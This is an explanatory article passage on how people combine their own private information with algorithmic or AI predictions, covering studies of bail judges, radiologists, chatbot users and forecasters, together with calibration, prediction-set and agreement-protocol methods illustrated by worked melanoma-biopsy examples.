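American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial can often see an algorithm's recommendation and are free to override it. They also learn things in court that the algorithm doesn't receive. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines such decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards. Outcomes are available only for released defendants, so the paper develops methods for estimating the accuracy of overrides despite the missing outcomes.

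They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

A simple average would hide the judges who succeeded. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely than the others to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. All the judges could learn more than the algorithm did, so the successful ones differed in which facts they let change their decisions, not in their access to private information.

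### Radiologists with clinical histories

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) reports an experiment that controlled what participants knew, which the bail study did not. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions did not use the history, so it was private information for the radiologists who saw it.

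The histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not do so consistently. Amin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such predictions can make diagnosis worse in some circumstances. So the radiologists could use private information but had difficulty combining it with the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and didn't allow for both coming partly from the same image. The experimenters concluded that unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with the AI's help.

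The experiment fits a wider pattern from those years. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. These systems are now old, and models have since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, such losses become more common as models improve, unless people have information the models lack or get better at combining their own judgment with the model's output.

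### Shared evidence and misplaced trust

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn the two mistakes into a mathematical model. A user and an AI each have a number of clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the user already has. Each side sums up its clues as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because on this scale independent pieces of evidence simply add. A user who makes both mistakes decides by the sign of

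$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A,$$

where $\ell_H$ is the user's evidence, $\ell_A$ is the AI's, and $\beta$ is the user's trust. Full trust is $\beta = 1$, and a lower value means that the user discounts the AI.

The formula contains no $\lambda$, so this user treats all the AI's clues as new. Economists call the mistake correlation neglect, and it amounts to counting the shared clues twice. A user who weighted the evidence correctly would always do at least as well as either side alone, in line with Good's theorem. With correlation neglect, the pair does worse than the user alone whenever

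$$\frac{\tau_A}{\tau_H} < \frac{\beta + 2\lambda - 2}{\beta},$$

where $\tau_A$ and $\tau_H$ measure how much evidence the AI and the user have.

For a user who is right 76% of the time alone, fully trusts the AI and already has 90% of its clues, the right-hand side is 0.8. As the AI improves from guessing to 65% accuracy, the pair's accuracy falls from 76% to 75%. It then rises, passing the user's own level once the AI is about 74% accurate. By 77%, the AI does better alone than with the user, so the pair is the best option only between those two levels. If the user had only 30% of the AI's clues, the AI would never make the user less accurate, and the pair would remain the best option until the AI was about 86% accurate.

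Distrust can partly make up for correlation neglect. If the user gives the AI half weight ($\beta = 0.5$), the right-hand side falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so fewer weak AIs do harm. Telling people to trust an AI more can therefore make them less accurate if they don't realise how much of its evidence they already have. The drawback of distrust is that an AI doesn't need to be as strong to outperform the pair.

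### How a better model can make the pair worse

In these calculations, making the AI more capable lowers accuracy only while it has less than half as much evidence as the user, and the loss is small. This is because the overlap stays fixed as the AI improves. A larger loss is possible when the AI improves by learning something the user already knew.

For the same 1,000 melanoma patients, if a missed melanoma is only twice as bad as a needless biopsy, the decision threshold is 33%. The old model gives every patient an 8% risk. The doctor has learned to multiply the odds by 4 when a patient reports a change, and correctly arrives at 25.8% for those patients. This is still below the threshold, so the doctor orders no biopsies and misses all 80 melanomas, for a loss of 80 × 2 = 160.

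The developer then releases a better model that can detect growth from the photo. It gives 25.8% to exactly the 124 patients who would report a change, and 5.5% to the rest. The doctor, who hasn't heard about the improvement, still multiplies the odds by 4 and gets 58%.

| Who decides | Biopsies | Right decisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with the old model | 0 | 920 | 160 |
| New model alone | 0 | 920 | 160 |
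| Doctor with the new model | 124 | 860 | 188 |

The new model's probabilities are more accurate than the old one's, but the doctor and model together are less accurate because the doctor still uses the same rule to adjust them. The new model already takes into account information that only the doctor had before, so the doctor should have stopped adjusting for it.

### Evidence from people working with chatbots

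Kong and colleagues also measured the two mistakes in ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone, then saw a response from one of two 2024 models and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

| Model | Model alone | Worker with model |
|---|---|---|
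| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Across both groups, workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with a model. Those with GPT-4o would have been right more often if they had always accepted its answer. With the weaker Llama model, the difference in accuracy between workers using it and the model alone could easily be due to chance.

Workers in this study seem to have erred mainly by trusting the AI too little. By the study's estimate, they gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight it deserved. This probably overstates their distrust, because the researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts, while workers saw only one response. Even a perfectly rational worker couldn't give full weight to a success rate she hadn't seen. Overlap was low, at about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in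 moral reasoning. With trust at 28.5%, correlation neglect would make a worker less accurate than she was alone only if the overlap were above 0.86.

A simulation shows what better-calibrated trust might achieve. When a worker and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so in 70%. This raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real workers, who, unlike the rule, could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

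None of these workers had private information about the questions, so the results leave the case of the broken leg untouched.

### When a gain is certain

The studies so far evaluate users' decisions with hindsight. At the time, a user may have no idea how good a model is at the task, particularly if the model is new or nobody has answered the question before. Byun and Wilder ask when such a user can be certain that using the model will help.

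In their basic setting, the user wants to estimate a number $\theta$, such as the effect of a planned experiment. The user's own estimate is $H$ and the model's is $A$, and the penalty is the squared error. The user knows how accurate $H$ is, and can learn how $H$ and $A$ vary together by asking the model many questions. But the user doesn't know how closely $A$ follows $\theta$, because finding out would mean running the experiments.

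A rule for combining the user's estimate with the model's is safe only if its expected error is lower than the user's own under every possibility the user takes seriously. Such a rule exists if the user is sure that the model's estimates rise with the truth by at least some minimum amount, and that the user's and model's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Negative correlation means that when the user's estimate is too high, the model's tends to be too low.

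Suppose the user's errors and the model's are negatively correlated. Among cases in which the user gives the same estimate, a higher truth means that the user has erred further downwards. The model's estimate tends to be higher in these cases, both because it rises with the truth and because the model's errors tend to go up when the user's go down. A model estimate that is higher than the user would have expected is therefore a reliable sign that the truth is higher too, and the user can safely move a small distance towards the model's estimate.

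If errors are positively correlated, the second effect works against the first, and an unexpectedly high estimate from the model may mean nothing. A guaranteed gain is then possible only if

$$\gamma < \delta \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest covariance between the model's estimate and the truth that the user considers possible, and $\gamma$ is the largest possible covariance between the user's errors and the model's. The fraction is the share of the variation in the user's estimates that is error. The formula assumes that the user's estimates are scaled so that, without the model, $H$ is the best prediction. The inequality requires the covariance between the errors to be smaller than the model's minimum covariance with the truth multiplied by the user's share of error. The guaranteed reduction in squared error is the square of the difference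 between the two sides of the inequality, divided by $\mathrm{Var}(A)$.

For example, let the truth and the model's estimates both have a variance of 1, let $\delta$ be 0.5, and let 20% of the variation in the user's estimates be error. The user's squared error alone is 0.20. If the errors are uncorrelated, the user is guaranteed to reduce it to 0.19. If the model is only as good as the user's minimum assumption, the user is no longer guaranteed any improvement once the errors have a correlation of 0.29. For a worse user, half of whose variation is error, that point comes at a correlation of 0.58. So when errors are positively correlated, people whose own estimates are poor can most safely rely on an unfamiliar model. Byun and Wilder describe this as a movement towards automation instead of complementarity.

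The condition is so strict because the user is uncertain about the model. A user who knew exactly how the model's estimates relate to the truth could benefit from them unless they were completely redundant, however the errors were correlated.

The condition is encouraging for people with private information. Suppose a product's sales are the sum of a seasonal part, which the software predicts, and the effect of a promotion, which only the manager knows about, and that the two are unrelated. Among months with the same total sales, a larger seasonal part means a smaller promotion effect. An estimate based only on the season is therefore too high when an estimate based only on the promotion is too low. The errors are negatively correlated because the two estimates are based on different causes. If the manager also uses the sales graph, as the software does, the two estimates will share some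 errors.

### Do people and language models make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and on 43 social science survey experiments, for which people and the models predicted effect sizes. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 in ForecastBench and 0.22 in the survey experiments. Safe combination brought no measurable gain in ForecastBench. In the survey experiments, it reduced squared error by less than 3% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

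The ForecastBench figure should be read with caution, and the survey experiments are probably a better guide. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, so some correlation between their errors is unavoidable. The ForecastBench errors are also strangely large. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give a squared error of 0.25, but the human forecasts had 0.514 and the model's 0.451.

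The researchers then tried to make the model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions, for example by asking it to correct for likely human errors or to reason differently from the forecasters. Only one attempt produced a negative correlation between the model's errors and people's. Asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34, and the safe combination then reduced the squared error by about 6%. The contrarian model was less accurate than the original, with a squared error of 0.035 compared with 0.029, but it was more useful to combine with human forecasts.

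These forecasters and models drew largely on public knowledge, so one would expect them to share errors. But nobody has shown that a doctor who has spoken to a patient makes the same errors as a model that saw only the photo.

### Whether to trust your own information

People do well to trust the facts they have, but not their overall impressions of a case. The pathologists were right to believe what they saw on the slides, but a formula made better use of it than they did. A doctor who hears that a lesion has changed should adjust the model's probability by roughly the amount that fact warrants. Judging the whole case afresh would take the new fact into account but lose the benefit of the model's skill.

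The fact should also be one that the model did not receive and could not have inferred from its inputs. Users most need help judging this, since few of them know what a model's inputs are. A developer can tell them, and should update them when a new version begins to detect something they have been adjusting for.

The sales forecasts suggest that users should depart from a model rarely, but decisively when they have a reason. A small adjustment is more likely to be a reaction to noise if the user can't name a fact behind it. Users can write down the fact and an independent estimate before looking at the model's output. This takes little time, and the organisation can use the record to learn whose departures help.

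Without such a record, a user has to consider how people in the same position usually do. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, nine in ten judges lose accuracy by overriding the algorithm. A judge there who knows only this has little reason to assume that she is an exception. Her confidence in a particular override is weak evidence, because the judges who lost accuracy presumably felt confident too. She has better reason to override when she knows a relevant fact that the algorithm doesn't, such as that the defendant is in hospital with a broken leg.

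## Guarantees computed with the user's judgement included

Much of what a doctor learns from patients will never reach the hospital's records, because the hospital can't list in advance everything a patient might say. But it can record the doctor's own forecast before showing the model's output. That forecast may be a single number or a short list of diagnoses, and it reflects part of what the doctor has learned. Researchers have used such forecasts to build guarantees for probabilities, for prediction sets, and for exchanges in which user and model revise their answers in turn.

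### When trusting higher confidence leads to worse decisions

Calibrated probabilities often fail to help people decide, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) offer an explanation in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They consider a user who forms some confidence that a patient is ill, sees the model's confidence, and then decides whether to act. They assume the user trusts higher confidence more, so a doctor who would order a biopsy at one pair of confidences would also order it if one were higher and the other no lower. They prove that a perfectly calibrated model can make it impossible for such a user to decide optimally.

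Suppose the remote doctor receives two kinds of photo. The 1,000 patients from the earlier melanoma example send plain photos, and the model estimates each patient's risk at 8%. Another 1,000 send photos that show a ring of new pigment, and the model estimates each patient's risk at 12%. Before seeing the model's estimate, the doctor notes whether she is worried. She is worried about every patient who reports a recent change and no others.

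| Photo | Model's risk | Doctor worried | Patients | Melanoma | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | Yes | 124 | 32 | 25.8% |
| Plain | 8% | No | 876 | 48 | 5.5% |
| Ring | 12% | Yes | 800 | 104 | 13.0% |
| Ring | 12% | No | 200 | 16 | 8.0% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the first 1,000 patients and 120 of the second 1,000 have melanoma. The doctor's worry is also informative, because 14.7% of the patients she worries about have melanoma, compared with 5.9% of the others.

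Suppose a missed melanoma is four times as bad as a needless biopsy, so the decision threshold is 20%. The best policy is to order biopsies only for the 124 patients with a plain photo and a worried doctor. This results in 92 needless biopsies and 168 missed melanomas, for a loss of 92 + 168 × 4 = 764. But a doctor who trusts higher confidence more can't follow this policy. If she orders a biopsy when she is worried and the model reports 8%, she must also order one when she is worried and the model reports 12%. That adds 696 needless biopsies and raises the loss to 1,044. Her best option under this rule is to order no biopsies, for a loss of 800. Following the model alone gives the same loss, so her private information doesn't reduce it.

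The problem arises because the user's evidence overlaps with the model's. In the example, a report of a change adds little when a ring in the photo already shows growth, but it adds a lot when the photo is plain. Better calibration would not help, because the model already reports the exact $\Pr(Y \mid X)$.

The result is consistent with Good's theorem, because a doctor who had the table could decide optimally. It concerns people who have to find a good rule without the table and are unlikely to try acting on the lower figure but not on the higher one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found support for this assumption in 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans, who judged the period of paintings, sarcasm in online comments, the city in a photo, and whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. In all four tasks, people moved more towards an answer when the AI was more confident in it.

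### Calibrating to the user's confidence

Write $H$ for the confidence the user records beforehand and $B$ for the model's stated probability. The model is human-aligned if the event never becomes less likely when both confidences rise or stay the same:

$$\Pr(Y \mid H = h, B = b) \;\le\; \Pr(Y \mid H = h', B = b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'.$$

The example violates this condition. When the doctor is worried, the true risk falls from 25.8% to 13% as the model's estimate rises from 8% to 12%. Under perfect alignment, there is always an optimal rule under which higher confidence gets more trust.

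Developers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which means calibrating the model separately within each level of the user's confidence. This is the group-wise calibration described earlier, with patients grouped by the doctor's recorded judgement. In the example, the model would output 25.8% or 13% when the doctor is worried, and 5.5% or 8% when she isn't. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the figure exceeds 20% then achieves the lowest possible loss, 764.

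If the model is calibrated at every level of the user's confidence, the true risk at any pair of confidences is $b$, so a higher $b$ always means a higher risk. If calibration is off by at most $\alpha/2$ at each level, the errors at two levels can together violate this ordering by at most $\alpha$.

The recalibrated figure already accounts for the doctor's worry, so she has to stop adjusting for it, just as she would with a new model that can detect growth from the photo. The mathematics guarantees that a good simple rule exists, but someone has to tell the doctor what it is.

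Real models are only approximately aligned. If violations are no larger than $\alpha$, the best rule that trusts higher confidence more has an expected loss per patient within

$$\alpha\left(L_{\text{miss}} + \tfrac{3}{2}\,L_{\text{needless}}\right)$$

of the optimum, where the two losses are those of a missed illness and a needless treatment. (The full definition also lets the developer set aside a share $\alpha/2$ of the cases at each level of the user's confidence.) In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.128 and the bound is about 0.70 per patient, or 1,400 for all 2,000. The actual shortfall is 36, and ordering no biopsies costs only 800, so the bound says nothing useful here. With violations of one percentage point it would be 110.

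A developer can achieve multicalibration by grouping past cases by the user's confidence level, splitting each group by the model's score into bins with equal numbers of cases, and replacing the scores in each bin with the frequency observed there. More bins or confidence levels require more cases, and still more are needed if users rarely choose one of the levels. Halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many cases.

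### Do people decide better with an aligned model?

The four tasks give only weak evidence that violations of alignment make people with the AI's help do worse relative to the AI alone. People with help beat the AI alone only in the city task, which also had the fewest violations. But in the other tasks, the shortfall didn't grow with the size of the violations. In the income task, the largest violation was about 30 percentage points, yet people with help reached 79.9%, against 80.0% for the AI alone, on a measure of how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. In the painting task, the largest violation was about 6 points, but people with help reached only 82.0%, against the AI's 86.7%.

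In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment in which they could vary alignment. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could revise their guess. Each correct final guess earned a point worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

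The participants had information that the AI lacked. Each AI figure applied to two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the figure implied and one with fewer. The AI was right on average, but only the participants saw cards that could help tell the two kinds of pile apart.

The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards to show. One group saw a fair sample. For a second group, the game exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure. For a third, it did the opposite, for example showing fewer red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's figure, so the participants' evidence pointed the wrong way. A fourth group saw cards chosen the same way as the third, but the researchers had recalibrated its AI to participants' confidence, using data from 302 other players. Each group had about 100 people, and the study's total of 703 includes the 302 other players.

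| Cards shown | AI | Largest alignment violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | Original | 0.06 |
| Difference exaggerated | Original | 0.10 |
| Misleading | Original | 0.20 |
| Misleading | Recalibrated | 0.12 |

When a participant's first guess was not the best one, the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often than the misled group, by at least 15 percentage points. But the groups differed in the cards they saw as well as in alignment, so the fairer comparison is between the two groups with misleading cards. In that comparison, recalibration raised the share of best final guesses by about 2 percentage points, whether the first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for a gain was decisive only when the first guess had been right. When it had been wrong, the odds in favour of any gain were 2.59 to 1.

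Two points is a small gain for data from 302 people, although recalibration removed only part of the misalignment. The setting was also unusual, because few professionals have private information that systematically misleads them.

The best results that participants could in theory have achieved hardly differed between the groups, so if alignment matters much, it must matter in some other way. It may make a good rule easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a user who makes $T$ decisions, sees the outcome after each one, and tries to lose as little as possible compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If the user has $m$ levels of confidence and the model has $k$, every learning method has a total shortfall of at least order $\sqrt{mkT}$ in some situation. Under perfect alignment,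 a simple method keeps the shortfall to order $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, however large $k$ is.

If a user has four levels of confidence and a model has ten, alignment reduces what she has to learn from 40 separate decisions to four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence. She acts on the model's figure when it is above the cut-off for her level. The method uses past cases at each level to pick the cut-off that would have worked best.

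Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning programs on the records of the card game and the four earlier tasks. Alignment was imperfect in all five tasks, but programs that assumed it still lost less than one that learned each pair of confidences separately. The income task was the exception, because the event often became less likely as the AI's confidence rose. The results indicate how hard the problem is, but they don't measure how quickly people learn. The analysis also assumes that the user always finds out the truth, whereas a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out.

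### A list that user and model build together

For prediction sets, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, reverse the usual order. The user first proposes a list of possible answers, and the model then removes some answers and adds others. Write $D$ for the doctor's list and $C$ for the final one. The final list should be as short as possible on average while meeting two requirements:

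$$\Pr(Y \notin C \mid Y \in D) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr(Y \in C \mid Y \notin D) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The left-hand requirement limits harm by letting the model remove the true diagnosis in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases where the doctor's list contains it. The right-hand requirement ensures a benefit by making the model add the true diagnosis in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the cases where the doctor's list omits it.

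The solution uses the model's probability for each answer, but with one cut-off for answers on the doctor's list and another for the rest. Usually the cut-off is lower for listed answers, so the model keeps a diagnosis the doctor proposed even when it would not have added that diagnosis itself. To set the cut-offs, a developer takes the following steps:

1. Collect past cases with known answers, together with the list the user proposed in each.
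2. Separate the cases in which the user's list contained the true answer from those in which it didn't.
3. In each group, compute the usual score of the true answer, 1 minus the model's probability for it.
4. Find a conformal threshold for each group, with error rate $\varepsilon$ where the user's list was right and $\delta$ where it was wrong.
5. In a new case, keep each listed answer that meets the first threshold, and add each unlisted answer that meets the second.

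If the past cases and the new case, together with the users' lists, are exchangeable, the rank argument for split conformal prediction applies within each group, and both requirements hold. Overall coverage then depends on how often the users' lists are right. If they are right 72% of the time, a 5% harm limit and a 70% recovery target imply coverage of at least 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.70, or 88%.

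Noorani and colleagues compared the combined lists with the user's own lists and with lists from the model alone, which they set to similar coverage where they could. Each entry gives coverage and average length.

| Task | User's list | Combined list | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily distorted photos | 80.1%, 2.00 | 90.2%, 1.49 | 90.7%, 1.65 |
| Less distorted photos | 92.6%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.43 | 97.6%, 2.27 |
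| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

Combined lists made with a good model could be shorter than the user's and still include the correct diagnosis more often. Those made with the weaker GPT-4o also included it more often, but they were longer. Even then, the user's lists helped the model greatly, because without them it needed lists of nine diagnoses to reach 90% coverage.

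However, no individual user produced any of these lists. For the photos, the researchers pooled several people's answers and took the most frequent one or two. For the diagnoses of synthetic patients, they took the top entries from a rule-based program's list. In a further test, on crime rates, they made the "human" intervals by adding noise to the true values. The results show that the method can combine two sources of information, but they don't measure what a doctor who has talked to a patient would contribute.

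### What the two error rates leave out

Both requirements depend on whether the user's list contains the truth, which nobody knows when the user has to decide. A doctor who sees that the model has removed a diagnosis can't tell whether the harm limit applies to this patient.

Among the 1,000 patients with plain photos, the doctor lists both "melanoma" and "harmless" when the lesion has changed, and only "harmless" when it hasn't. Her list includes the correct diagnosis for 952 patients, but it misses the 48 melanomas among patients who report no change.

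Suppose the hospital calibrates on these patients with a harm limit of 5% and a recovery target of 70%. The doctor's list is right in 952 cases, of which 32 (3.4%) are melanomas. Because 3.4% is below the harm limit, the model can remove "melanoma" from every list that contains it. All 48 cases in which the doctor's list is wrong are melanomas, and the model can't distinguish those patients from the rest. To meet the recovery target, it has to add "melanoma" to every list that lacks it.

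| Recent change | Patients | Risk of melanoma | Doctor's list | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 124 | 25.8% | Melanoma, harmless | Harmless |
| No | 876 | 5.5% | Harmless | Melanoma, harmless |

Both requirements hold, and overall coverage rises from 95.2% to 96.8%, but the final lists include melanoma for exactly the patients who are less likely to have it. The example is extreme because the model cannot distinguish one patient from another, but the problem has a general cause. The harm limit is an average over all cases in which the user is right, and most of these may be easy. A limit of 3% would have kept the doctor's "melanoma" on the list, but every patient's list would then have included both diagnoses.

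The proof that two cut-offs give the shortest lists has a different gap. It assumes that the user's list depends only on the model features $X$, so the doctor would always give identical lists for patients with identical photos. But a doctor with private information also uses what the patient said. The doctor's list is therefore itself evidence about the diagnosis, and $\Pr(Y \mid X)$ is no longer the right probability to compare with the cut-offs.

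Suppose the doctor lists melanoma whenever a lesion has changed, whether or not the photo has a pigment ring. The model gives melanoma a probability of 8% for a plain photo and 12% for one with a ring, so a stricter cut-off drops melanoma for plain photos first. But the warning is more valuable for plain photos, because when the doctor has listed melanoma, it is the true diagnosis for 25.8% of patients with a plain photo and only 13% of those with a ring.

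The error guarantees hold despite this objection, because they need only exchangeability. Optimality could hold too, because the derivation works the same way if the model's probability also accounts for the doctor's list, $\Pr(Y \mid X, D)$. But the developer would have to train or recalibrate the model on past lists, as with multicalibration, and would need enough cases for each kind of list.

### Users who change, and several rounds of lists

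A doctor who works with such a system for a year may change how she writes her lists, for example by leaving out a diagnosis she expects the model to add. New cases then no longer resemble the calibration cases, and the guarantee fails. Noorani and colleagues call this human-to-AI adaptation and give a second version of the method that adjusts its cut-offs after every case.

When the true answer was on the user's list, this version updates only the threshold for listed answers. With step size $\eta$, it raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\varepsilon)$ if the final list missed the truth and lowers it by $\eta\varepsilon$ if it didn't. When the truth was not on the user's list, it updates the threshold for unlisted answers in the same way, with $\delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Over time, the two error rates approach their targets however the user behaves. For example, with a step size of 0.05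 and a harm limit of 5%, the harm rate over 1,000 cases in which the user was right must be within about 2 percentage points of 5%. Like the earlier guarantees, this one applies to a long-run average, and it requires the true answer after every case.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations. In each round, the user proposes a list and writes a message, and the model replies with its own list and message. The user decides when to stop. The software adjusts its thresholds after each case. It can't calibrate on a fixed set of old conversations, because the model's reply can change the user's next list.

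"Harm" has several possible meanings in a conversation, and the user or organisation chooses one. For example, the model might have to keep the true answer whenever the user's latest list contains it, or only if the user has listed it twice in a row, or if the user has ever listed it. Over $T$ cases, the share in which the model breaks the chosen rule is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

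This limit applies to all cases, including those in which the user was wrong. If the user's list contains the truth in half of all cases, a 5% limit allows the model to remove the truth in 10% of the cases in which the user was right.

In one test, two language models each had information the other lacked. One played the doctor and received a synthetic patient's demographic details and a few symptoms, while the other received different symptoms. When the researchers allowed more harm, the simulated doctor abandoned correct first answers more often.

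They also ran a study with 50 people and 1,000 conversations. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers for how many triangles or other shapes it contained. An AI assistant that had received a noisy version of the image replied with its own list of numbers, and the participants looked again briefly and revised their ranges. With one version of the assistant, participants whose first range contained the true number dropped that number 5.1% of the time when the assistant's list included it, and 35.3% of the time when the list didn't. With another version, participants whose first range missed the true number added it 35.8% of the time when the assistant listed it, and 6.4% of the time when it didn't.

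These differences probably overstate the assistant's influence, because an image that misleads the model may also be hard for people. The random assignment of participants to assistants with different settings gives better evidence. People whose assistant had a 30% harm limit abandoned correct answers more often than those whose assistant had a 5% limit. The groups were small, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that users pay attention to what the model leaves out, which makes wrongly removing an answer harmful.

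### Exchanging predictions until they agree

Some researchers let the user and the model revise their estimates as equals. They build on a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, who proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree about a probability, even if they have seen different evidence. Later work showed that such people reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their current probabilities, without revealing their evidence.

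Real users and models aren't perfectly rational, so Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, require much less. The model states a prediction, the user replies with another, the model revises its own, and so on until the two are close. Each side has to be right on average among cases with the same current prediction $v$ from that side and the same last prediction $v'$ from the other:

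$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \text{own prediction} = v,\ \text{other's last prediction} = v'\,] = v.$$

They call this conversation calibration. It depends only on the latest pair of predictions, so software can learn to satisfy it from a manageable amount of data.

A little algebra shows why the conversation leads to agreement. If the average outcome in a group of cases is $v$, replacing the prediction $v'$ with $v$ reduces the average squared error by $(v - v')^2$. If the two sides still differ by at least $m$ in a share $\delta$ of all cases in each round, then each round cuts the average squared error by at least $m^2\delta$. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the error is also between 0 and 1, so this can continue for at most $1/(m^2\delta)$ rounds. Because every change of mind lowers the average error, the final predictions are more accurate than either side's first ones, and long conversations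 bring larger gains.

Agreeing within 5 percentage points in 90% of cases could take up to 4,000 rounds, although most conversations would presumably end much sooner. The corresponding limit is 200 rounds if the two sides exchange only recommended actions, such as "biopsy" or "no biopsy". This version also suits doctors who would rather not state probabilities.

For a patient with a plain photo and a changed lesion, the model and the doctor agree after one exchange. The model gives 8% and the doctor replies with 25.8%. The model has learned from past cases what that reply means, so it changes its estimate to 25.8%.

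Such a model can also correct a doctor who counts evidence twice. For a patient with a ring and a changed lesion, the model gives 12%, and a doctor who multiplies the odds by 4 replies with 35%. The model has learned that only 13% of such patients have melanoma, so it answers with 13%. On average, a conversation-calibrated model's answer is at least as accurate as the forecast it responds to, whoever made that forecast. But the full guarantee also requires the user to be calibrated, including when replying to the model, and the developer can ensure calibration only for the software. The radiologists and online workers in the experiments described earlier gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which suggests that many users would not be calibrated.

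### Agreement without all the information

Agreement doesn't mean that the two sides have pooled everything they know. Suppose each has seen a different one of two fair coin tosses. Both put the probability of a match at 50%, so they agree immediately, even though the two results together would show whether the tosses match.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) identifies when this can't happen. In the long run, the final predictions are at least as accurate as the best that a chosen class of formulas could make from both sides' information, provided two conditions hold. First, whenever a formula that uses both sides' information predicts better than a constant guess, a formula that uses only one side's information must also do at least slightly better than a constant. The coin example breaks this condition. Second, each side must predict as well as any of its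 own formulas could, for every pair of recent predictions.

Linear formulas, which add up the facts with fixed weights, satisfy the condition for any population. So a doctor and a model that follow the protocol can match the best linear formula based on all the facts they have between them, without showing each other those facts. This result doesn't cover facts that matter only in combination, such as a drug that is dangerous only with a certain gene.

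The exchange itself is essential. Suppose a model uses a heart patient's weight gain to estimate how much fluid the patient has retained, and a nurse knows how much of the gain came from heavy boots. If the nurse makes a forecast before hearing the model's estimate, she can offer only the average for all patients, because the boots are unrelated to fluid. Combining the two initial forecasts therefore cannot recover what she knows. Once she hears the model's estimate, she can correct it for the boots. Collina and colleagues prove more generally that even when linear formulas are best for each side and for both together, the two initial predictions may not contain enough information to match the best joint prediction.

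Private information is often of this kind in practice. The Allegheny call screener who knew that the father was in jail had reason to distrust one input to the risk score. A forecast she recorded before seeing the score might not have reflected this, so a method that relied on such forecasts could have missed it.

### What a recorded forecast costs and omits

All these methods need a judgement from the user in every case, including the easy ones. If doctors record forecasts only for patients who worry them, the calibration cases are a selected group, and the guarantee doesn't cover other patients. Like the tests for private information, the methods also need true outcomes, and the user usually has to make a forecast before seeing the model's output, which takes time on a busy ward.

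Forecasts also differ between people. One doctor may record "worried" for a tenth of her patients and a colleague for half of his, so the same word represents different risks. If the hospital calibrates on both doctors together, the model's figure will be too low for her worried cases and too high for his. Calibrating separately for each doctor would correct this but leave less data for each, and a new doctor would start with none. A doctor may also notice that recording "worried" raises the model's figure, and start recording it whenever she wants to justify a biopsy. Software that keeps adjusting will eventually give her "worried" less weight, but only after a run of wrong figures.

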